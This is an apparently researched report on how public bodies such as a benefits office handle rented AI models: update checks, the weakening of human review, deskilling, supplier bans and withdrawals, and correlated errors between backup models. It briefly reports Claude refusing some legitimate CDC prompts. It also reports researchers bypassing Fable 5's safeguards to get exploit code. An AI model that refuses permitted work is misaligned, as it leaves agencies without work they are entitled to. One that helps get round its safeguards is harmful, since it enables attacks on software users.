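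The proposal draws on 143 change logs that five AI companies published between October 2023 and January 2025. The analysis found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. If most updates belong in the top tier, the scheme would save less work than readers might expect from its name. Because so few updates focus on safety and security, a fast route for safety repairs would be a small exception to the stricter rule.

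Sorting changes by type can be a poor guide to their effects. Anthropic's limit on answer length looked minor but made Claude Code worse. A stricter safety filter might block genuine claims. Launching an app on a new type of phone, which the post would place in the top tier, may not affect the benefits office.

The office can match the amount of checking to the system's measured results and to what the system is allowed to do. Running the regression set takes little staff time once the labels exist, so the office can do it after every change it knows of, including urgent repairs. Labelling new claims is slow and expensive, so the office can do it only when an update does badly on the set or a change gives the system more authority. For an urgent security repair, the office could run the must-pass claims the same day, switch to the repaired version, and have caseworkers review the quick-payment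 pile until the full results are in.

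## How human checking weakens

Having caseworkers review the claims that the system selects for quick payment protects families only if the caseworkers can still recognise a claim that was wrongly selected. They could do this when the office ran its trial. After a year in which the system has sorted most claims correctly, caseworkers may read each claim less closely, the office may have fewer of them, and the newest may never have sorted a claim without the system.

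The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Companies automated a process because a machine controlled it better than a person, then asked a person to watch the machine and step in when it failed. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Operators who no longer ran the plant by hand also lost practice, and they knew less about its current state when they had to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

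Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) covers managers as well as operators. It uses "misuse" for relying on a machine too much, "disuse" for ignoring one that would help, and "abuse" for automating work without considering how well people can do the rest. If the benefits office cuts its checking team because the system has done well, that could be abuse, and the overstretched caseworkers who remain are more likely to misuse the system. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), argued that people should trust a machine as much as its abilities justify. This is hard with a rented model, because caseworkers base their trust on months of experience with one version and the provider can replace it overnight.

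### A better system and less careful checkers

Suppose the office's system sorts 5% of claims wrongly and caseworkers catch 80% of the mistakes. Out of 1,000 claims, the system gets 50 wrong, the caseworkers catch 40 and 10 get through. A better model then cuts the error rate to 1%, but the caseworkers see so few mistakes that they start to skim, and they catch only 40%. Now the system gets 10 wrong, the caseworkers catch 4 and 6 get through. If e is the system's error rate and d is the share of errors that people catch, the share of claims with an uncaught error is

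r = e(1 − d)

The system makes a fifth as many errors, but r falls only from 1.0% to 0.6%.

That is still an improvement. In this example the office can't end up worse off than before, because r would be 1.0% even if the caseworkers caught nothing. But a smaller improvement in the model could do harm. If the error rate fell only to 2% and the caseworkers' attention declined just as much, r would rise to 1.2%.

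The manager can easily miss the decline in checking because she sees only the errors that caseworkers report. Reported errors have fallen from 40 to 4 per 1,000 claims, which looks like a tenfold improvement. If she assumes that caseworkers still catch 80% of errors, she will estimate that the system makes five and that one gets through, when six actually do. Four caseworkers share the 1,000 claims. Each used to find ten errors a week and now finds one, so moving some of them to other work would seem sensible.

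Suppose she does, and the remaining caseworkers can review only half the claims. They catch 2 of the 10 errors, so r is 0.8%. Then the provider releases an update that brings the error rate back to 5%. The caseworkers catch 10 of the 50 errors and 40 get through, four times as many as at the beginning, although the system is no worse than it was then. The caseworkers may become more alert as they find more mistakes, but they still can't review the other half of the claims.

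### When people follow a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some of the evidence for it comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. In one, doctors moved their eyes less when software marked possible growths in the bowel for them. In the other, physicians became worse at detecting breast cancer on X-rays when they expected help from AI.

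Looking at less of the picture can be reasonable. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguished automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a job less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to the rest. For example, a doctor might spend more time exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. Van de Sande and colleagues argued that skill reallocation becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong.

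People don't defer to machines as readily as the usual account of automation bias suggests. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

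A second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow advice from either an algorithm or an expert when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform poorly. A third experiment, with civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, but it did not find the ethnic pattern. It took place soon after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm had discriminated against families, so the officials may have been unusually alert to the danger.

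*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They were similarly more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

All these experiments measured reactions to particular pieces of advice and did not follow people through months of accurate output, so they can't rule out the slow loss of attention that Bainbridge described. They do suggest which errors a caseworker will miss. If she already suspects self-employed people of hiding income, she may accept every recommendation to examine their claims closely but question a recommendation to pay one quickly. A detection rate of 40% could then be an average of 70% for errors that surprise her and 10% for errors that fit her suspicion.

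### More work than the reviewers can read

Even attentive reviewers can fall behind when AI increases the amount of work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted per month. Pull requests are proposed changes to the code, which colleagues normally review before they are accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

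The company approached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the total number rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%.

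The table applies those shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed with a human-written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People at the company were therefore doing more reviews than before, including more with comments. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, but it seems unlikely that all of them did at twice the volume.

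It is less clear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or perhaps much of the earlier human review had found little that mattered. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects, service failures and problems that make code harder to maintain. They studied a single company, which had generous AI budgets and many new projects, and they do not claim to have isolated the cause of the trends in review.

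Some public bodies already have too few people for this kind of checking. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a person involved in AI tasks was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, but an official from US Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping people involved.

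Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges, ran on networks that the agency had analysed and monitored continuously, and were covered by a good system for managing risk. These measures sensibly limit the damage an agent can do to an agency's computers. But they would not reveal that an agent with the right permissions had misclassified a claim, because the network traffic would look normal. An agency that removes the human reviewer needs some other way to find wrong answers, such as checking a random sample.

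The UK Ministry of Defence keeps human checks but, as Thomas reported, leaves them to individuals. Staff may check carefully, and the person who wrote a document often knows its subject best. But if the ministry doesn't collect the results, ten people can correct the same kind of mistake without anyone noticing that it recurs, and managers can't tell whether the checks are getting weaker. The software company at least had records that let outsiders work out how much people still reviewed.

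### Doctors working without their AI

Staff who rely on an AI system may also lose the ability to do the work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software for detecting growths. The centres switched it on or off according to the date of the examination, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

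The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

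The study was observational, so something else that changed over those months could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, and the new patients might have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which would have helped to test whether they were less careful.

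The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which could partly reflect an unusually good few months beforehand. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone before the AI was introduced. That gap could be chance, or it could mean that the software did not fully make up for a loss of vigilance or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. In a published reply to letters about the study, its lead researchers called it "hypothesis-generating".

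A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

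| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from those before. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

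Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the disagreement. When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be a habit that fades rather than a lasting loss of ability. If so, doctors at a hospital that gave up its software permanently would recover with time, but doctors whose software failed suddenly would still have the habits they formed with it.

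Very little other evidence exists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. A caseworker's judgement may not decline at the same rate as a doctor's visual search. The grid operator has more reason to worry about skills that staff rarely use. An engineer who has accepted the system's switching plans for three years may have to write one herself during a blackout, which is why operators practise manual control.

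### Checks that an organisation can test

Many laws and policies address these worries by requiring a person to review an AI system's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these rules require. As a result, he argued, the rules make a flawed system look acceptable and let officials and suppliers blame the reviewer when the system fails. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

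This seems right about a rule that requires only a human signature. In the benefits office, a caseworker who catches 40% of errors and one who catches 80% would both satisfy it. But the first would miss three times as many errors as the second, so the office has good reason to measure how many errors its caseworkers catch and to arrange the work so that they catch more.

The office can test how well its caseworkers catch errors by planting some. It takes old claims with known answers, puts them in the wrong pile and mixes them with the week's real work. Airport security software already does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the office plants 20 errors and requires caseworkers to find at least 13, a team that catches 80% of errors has about a 97% chance of passing, and a team that catches 40% has about a 2% chance. Twenty errors in a month's 4,000 claims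 would add little work.

The share of planted errors that caseworkers catch would also help the manager correct their estimate of the system's error rate. If caseworkers find 4 real errors per 1,000 claims and 40% of the planted ones, the system probably makes about 10 errors per 1,000. Planted errors may also help caseworkers stay alert by giving them something to find. They have to resemble real mistakes, or caseworkers will learn to recognise them, and the office must remove them before it pays the claims.

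Caseworkers could also judge a claim before they see the system's answer. This prevents them from copying it, but it saves no reading time, so the office might do it for a random 50 claims a week, which would take about 12 hours. The Dutch police experiment suggests that a caseworker who has committed to an answer may accept the system's advice only when it agrees with her. A colleague who doesn't know which answer came from the system should therefore settle the disagreements.

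The evidence for this design is still limited. In the same reply, the Polish researchers wrote that behavioural research suggests "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an answer, might help restore critical thinking. But few studies have tested its effects on outcomes that matter to patients.

Rotation lets staff practise the whole job. Caseworkers could sort claims without the system in some weeks and check its work in others. Van de Sande and colleagues proposed something similar for doctors, with scheduled periods when the AI is off and separate measurements of performance with and without it, but did not test it. The Polish results give some reason for caution. Doctors there still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if the decline was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. The office should therefore measure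 its caseworkers' unaided accuracy rather than assume that rotation has preserved it.

Caseworkers also need enough time. Reviewing 1,000 claims a week at 15 minutes each takes seven people. If the office keeps only three and still expects them to review every claim, they will have about six minutes for each. The office could instead have them spend the full 15 minutes on each of about 430 claims, chosen at random, and leave the rest unread. If they caught 80% of the errors in the claims they read, they would catch about a third of all errors, which may be no better than a hurried look at every claim. But the office would know which claims had gone unread, and it could estimate the overall error rate from the ones its staff had read.

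He and colleagues recommend the same kind of openness to software companies. They advise setting targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review alongside any target for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person's approval. Their study did not test this advice, but following it would let managers see how much checking they would lose before they cut the review team, when they could still decide to slow the work down instead.

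## Losing access to a model, and failures shared through one supplier

Suppose the benefits office has kept only three of its seven caseworkers when the model that sorts its claims becomes unavailable for 19 days. Customers lost access to one of Anthropic's models for that long in June 2026. About 2,700 claims arrive in that time. At 15 minutes each, the three caseworkers can sort fewer than 1,200 by hand, so more than 1,500 are still waiting when the model is available again. With all seven caseworkers, the office would have kept up.

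### How much notice an organisation gets

An outage comes without warning, but the customer usually doesn't have to do anything to end it. If claims can wait a day, the office may not need a second model to cover outages.

Retirement is permanent, but the provider normally announces it in advance. In April 2026 DeepSeek gave customers about three months' notice that it would discontinue the name deepseek-chat. In that time the office could test a replacement on its regression set and then run it alongside the old model for a few weeks, but it couldn't repeat 30 weeks of clean checks.

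A supplier can prohibit a particular use, or its model can refuse particular requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The agency presumably learned of the problem when the prompts failed, whereas a dispute over what a contract allows can run for months before the customer loses anything.

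A government order can take effect the same day, and the provider may get no more warning than its customers.

An organisation may also be unable to get a model it planned to use. If a provider cancels or restricts a release, customers have to stay on the old model, which may already have a retirement date. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI received a request in summer 2026 to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Customers outside that group kept their existing models but had to delay any plans that depended on GPT-5.6.

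### The order to stop using Claude

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide its services.

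At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out.

Some agencies switched Claude off before they had worked out what depended on it. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff in December, according to *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, from the news site FedScoop. The department disabled the tool after the order, and the following Monday it told its divisions to start finding out what relied on Anthropic and what could replace it.

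The Treasury replaced Anthropic's products easily, according to a spokesman quoted in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. About 100 of its engineers had been using them to write software. The engineers switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and were testing xAI's Grok. They were a small group of specialists, several companies sold products for the same job, and engineers can run code to see whether it works.

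Thousands of users relied on StateChat, the State Department's chatbot, for summaries, drafts and translations. It already ran on several models, so officials could remove Claude and keep the tool. A source with direct knowledge of StateChat told FedScoop that the order had shown this design was right. The source spoke within days of the order, too early to know whether the translations had become worse.

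NASA had listed two chatbots that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and FedScoop could not establish whether either had another model to switch to. One was a pilot that helped staff edit documents and understand code. The other, for handling controlled but unclassified information, was only planned. NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline. Since neither chatbot was in full service, the agency probably wasn't relying on them much.

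The Pentagon relied on Claude. Shortly before the order, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only in unclassified ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, later acknowledged the difficulty of depending on one provider for classified networks. "We need to have more than one option," he said, according to the news site MeriTalk. He later cited agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to supply AI for those networks.

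Hegseth's original six-month deadline for removing Claude would have fallen on 27 August, but a memo in early March extended it to 2 September, and another in April extended it again (Breaking Defense, 2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining the people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer than installing a different model.

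The Treasury and State Department cases are encouraging, but people there mostly used Claude for work they would read or test themselves. Replacing a model that sorts 1,000 claims a week would be harder, because nobody reads most of its answers closely enough to notice that the new model makes different mistakes.

Agencies also had trouble knowing where they used Claude. FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories that 20 agencies had published for 2025 and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI that ran on Claude through Amazon's cloud, so a manager looking for contracts with Anthropic would have missed it.

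### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. The government argued that it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models. In a memo, Michael claimed that Anthropic might disable a model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to Anthropic's contract terms and to its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press.

Anthropic replied that it had no technical way to do what the memo described. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model stays the same until someone installs a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The government did not rebut this evidence.

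On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, who had already blocked the government's measures while the case continued, ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which requires a danger of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She ruled for the government on the claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim measures (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026).

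The ban continued, though, because the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a different law. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough, whatever the company's motive. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses one system at a time. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. Anthropic said it might seek further review.

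Months of uncertainty may have troubled customers as much as the ban itself. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July. On 2 September the commerce secretary said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", but the next day Michael wrote that the company was still a designated risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). An agency choosing a model for the next three years could not have planned around such conflicting statements.

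The Pentagon had more technical control over its model, Claude, than most customers get. It had a fixed version that it could test before use and that the supplier could not switch off. It still had to stop using the model because its own leaders ordered it to.

### The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order that barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access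 to Fable 5* (2026).

The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same things, and that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

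Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal by Axios' count, the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after the 19 days used in the benefits office example. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible" but gave no date.

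When the system came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before during routine coding. When the filter blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. An organisation that had approved Fable 5 on 11 June would therefore have had good reason to rerun its regression set before resuming work.

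Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. The case is therefore better evidence about how much notice customers get than about how much a withdrawal harms them. Hamilton Mann of the Artificial Integrity Institute, quoted in TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*, says the order was unusual because it removed a product after companies might already have built it into their work. A chip maker, by contrast, usually knows in advance which countries it can't sell to and plans accordingly.

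Customers would also have needed different backups for the February and June orders. In June, all of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer could have switched to Opus without changing supplier. In February, a US agency whose backup was a second Anthropic model would have lost both.

### Many organisations, one supplier

Suppose 20 agencies each face a 5% chance of losing their model in a given year. On average, one agency a year loses its model, whether they all use the same supplier or 20 unrelated ones. With unrelated suppliers, the chance that five or more agencies lose their models in the same year is about 0.3%. With a single supplier, that chance is 5%, because all 20 lose their models together.

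Each agency's own risk of losing access is the same whether or not other agencies use the same supplier, so no agency has a reason to choose a less popular one. Someone therefore has to assess the risk across all the agencies. Banking supervisors have a similar concern about banks. A shared loss is also harder to recover from, because 20 agencies will all ask the remaining suppliers for help in the same week.

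British politicians have worried about this since June. In a report of 7 July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, citing as evidence the restrictions on Anthropic's models and later limits on OpenAI's, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

The dependence extends to the computers that run the models. The Next Web (2026) reported that 95% of UK central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud providers in 2023/24. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said Amazon and Microsoft might account for as much as 80% of the government's cloud purchases, but officials did not know the exact figure. In The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026), she called the US Cloud Act a legal "kill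 switch". So far this is a warning, but the June withdrawal shows that the US government can cut off foreign customers' access to a model at short notice, though it used export controls rather than the Cloud Act.

Other figures suggest that dependence is less complete. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* traced 2,823 internet connections belonging to 19 departments and 10 councils. Microsoft, Google and Amazon accounted for 867 of them, or 31%. But these connections include email and the systems that verify users' identities, and a department that lost those might be unable to work even if its AI model was still running.

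In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the UK government, recommended keeping access to the best foreign models while building some domestic capability. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026), it suggested exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services. Such a model would be safe from a foreign export order, but if every department moved to it, they would all share its faults. It would be more useful as an alternative that departments had tested and could switch to than as a compulsory replacement. Onwurah thought it unlikely that Britain alone could build a national competitor to the American technology companies' services, and wanted it to work with France and Germany.

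### Why a second model may be a weak backup

A second model may not protect the benefits office, because it could make the same mistakes as the first or become unavailable at the same time.

Take the mistakes first. Let p be the chance that a model sorts a claim wrongly, and assume it is the same for both models. The correlation between their errors is

ρ = [P(both wrong) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

The term p² is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were unrelated. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the models are always wrong on the same claims. Rearranging gives

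P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 5% and the errors are unrelated, both models are wrong on 0.25% of claims, which is two or three of the office's 1,000 claims a week. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong on 2.6%, or about 26 claims a week. At that correlation, when the first model gets a claim wrong, the second has a 52.5% chance of getting it wrong too.

This matters most when the second model checks the first. The checker would be wrong on more than half of the first model's mistakes, while an office that assumed unrelated errors would expect one in 20. Sometimes the two models would choose different wrong piles, and the disagreement would still alert a caseworker.

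When the first model is withdrawn and the second replaces it, the office gets the second model's usual error rate of 5%, however correlated the two models' errors are. But if the first model sorted a family's claim wrongly and the family applies again after the switch, their chance of another mistake is 52.5%.

Language models' errors are likely to be correlated, partly because their training data overlaps, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed for models from three companies. The office adds another common cause when it gives both models the same instructions and reference documents. If those documents contain last year's savings limit, both models will probably apply it. Even Knight and Leveson's separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

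The office can measure the correlation on its own claims. In the earlier example of 500 claims, the old version got 25 wrong, the new version got 40 wrong, and both got 15 wrong. When the error rates differ, the formula becomes

ρ = [P(both wrong) − p₁p₂] / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

This gives a correlation of about 0.44. If the errors had been unrelated, both versions would have been wrong on only about two claims. Both versions came from one provider, and a model from a different company might do better. When choosing a checker, the office should compare each candidate's accuracy and the number of claims that it and the first model both get wrong. A poor model can have a low correlation with the first because it makes so many mistakes of its own.

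The same formula applies to availability. If each of two services is down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If their outages have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 27 hours. Outages might be correlated because the services share a cloud provider or login system, or because both are built on the same model, which could easily happen to an organisation that bought both Claude and a tool like Andesite's.

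The table shows which backups would have been available to a US agency that used an Anthropic model.

| Backup | Provider retires one model | June order | February order | Main model's cloud provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Anthropic model | Yes | Yes | No | Only if hosted elsewhere |
| A model from another US provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if hosted elsewhere |
| An open-weight model from another developer, on the agency's own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

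A British agency has more to worry about in the second row, because a future export order could cover several American companies at once.

### What preparation costs

An organisation first needs a list of the places where it uses AI and the model behind each one, as Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware advised in TechTarget. The Treasury's inventory shows why it is worth checking the list against what staff actually use. Some companies now also need such a list for legal reasons. National Law Review reports that defence contractors have been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers, say, an accounting tool that runs on Claude.

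Keeping instructions and tests portable takes little work. The benefits office stores its instructions, labelled claims and past results in its own files rather than in one provider's product, and every few months it runs them on a second model. It has to adjust the instructions for that model, since wording that works well with one may work badly with another. Its software must also handle small differences in format, such as "[Urgent]" in place of "[urgent]".

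A backup also needs a record of good performance. If the office sent 5% of its claims to the second model, it would take more than 11 years to collect 30,000 checked claims, the number it wanted for the first model. It could instead run both models on every claim, act only on the first model's answers and check both sets of answers against the same labels. The office would pay for a second subscription, and a second company would receive claimants' personal details.

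An open-weight model on the office's own machines avoids that disclosure, and no provider can retire it. Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, discusses this approach from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. The office would need suitable hardware, which may sit idle for most of the year, and staff who can run the model and install security fixes. The model might also make more errors than the best rented one. Having a copy wouldn't help if the office's own government banned the developer, a real possibility for Chinese models in the United States.

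Contracts can help with slower losses of access. The office could ask for six months' notice before a retirement, the right to stay on one snapshot until then, and disclosure of which model a product uses. It could also ask for its records in a usable format, help with moving, and the right to leave without penalty if a law or order forbids the product. A supplier may charge more for these terms or refuse them to a single benefits office, so a central purchasing body would have a better chance of getting them. During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude. But a contract could not have kept Fable 5 running on the evening of 12 June. At most, it could have entitled customers to a refund.

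Switching drills show whether the other preparations work. For one day, the office turns off its main model and sorts that day's 200 claims with the second one. It times the switch and has caseworkers check more claims than usual, because real families will depend on the results. On another day, caseworkers sort the claims by hand, so the office learns before an emergency whether it has enough of them. Seven caseworkers could finish 200 claims in a day, but three would finish only about 86.

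With three caseworkers, the office also has to decide in advance which claims come first. Households with no other income make up about 50 of its 1,000 claims a week, and sorting those by hand takes about 12 hours. The office could keep that up for months, as long as the claim form includes a direct question about other income so that staff can find these households without the model.

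## Decisions about people in public administration

Families who are unhappy with the benefits office can't take their claims to another one, so its managers can't treat a steady flow of applications as a sign that the office is sorting claims well. Unlike the benefits office, an online retailer that sets foolish prices loses shoppers and notices within days.

Mistakes also spread further than they did when people sorted the claims. Each of the office's seven caseworkers handled about 140 claims a week. If one of them misunderstood the savings limit, the mistake affected only her own claims, and a family that applied again would probably get a different caseworker. A system that applies the limit wrongly can repeat the error in all 1,000 claims, and again when the family reapplies.

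The office also owes people reasons and a chance to appeal. A claimant who is told that her savings were over the limit can send in a bank statement to disprove it. If she is told only that a computer gave her claim a risk score of 0.83, she has nothing to dispute. Sorting claims makes it harder to appeal, because a family whose claim is selected for close examination waits without being refused, and may have no formal decision to appeal against.

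### When the model changes between two claims

Two families in identical circumstances could apply in weeks 19 and 21 and have their claims put in different piles because the provider updated the model in week 20. In the earlier comparison of 500 claims, the new version put 8% in a different pile. At that rate, about 80 of the claims that arrived in week 19 would have gone to a different pile two weeks later. New laws also treat people differently depending on the date, but a legislature chooses and publishes that date. Nobody at the benefits office chose to treat these two families differently, and perhaps nobody knows that it happened.

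Even a good update raises a question of fairness to families whose claims the old version sorted. The new version corrected 10 of the old version's mistakes in those 500 claims, which suggests that the old version had been making about 20 such mistakes a week. The office could run the new version on the previous 12 weeks of claims and have caseworkers reread any that it puts in a different pile. They would need about 240 hours to reread about 960 claims, and might find 240 families whose claims the old version had put in the wrong pile.

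A person may appeal a decision long after the AI model used in it has been replaced. During the two years when DeepSeek repeatedly changed the model behind its alias deepseek-chat, no model stayed in place for more than about 21 weeks. An office using that alias during this period could not have rerun a claim on the same model six months later.

This often won't matter. An appeal body that looks at the claim afresh needs only the law and the claimant's evidence. But an investigator who wants to know whether the system treated foreign applicants worse needs the model itself. She would take real claims, change the names or nationalities and run them again, because the office's saved answers can't show what would have happened to the same claim under a different name. An office that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep the old version for these tests. An office that rents a closed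 model should run them while the provider still offers it, and keep the results.

### Robodebt

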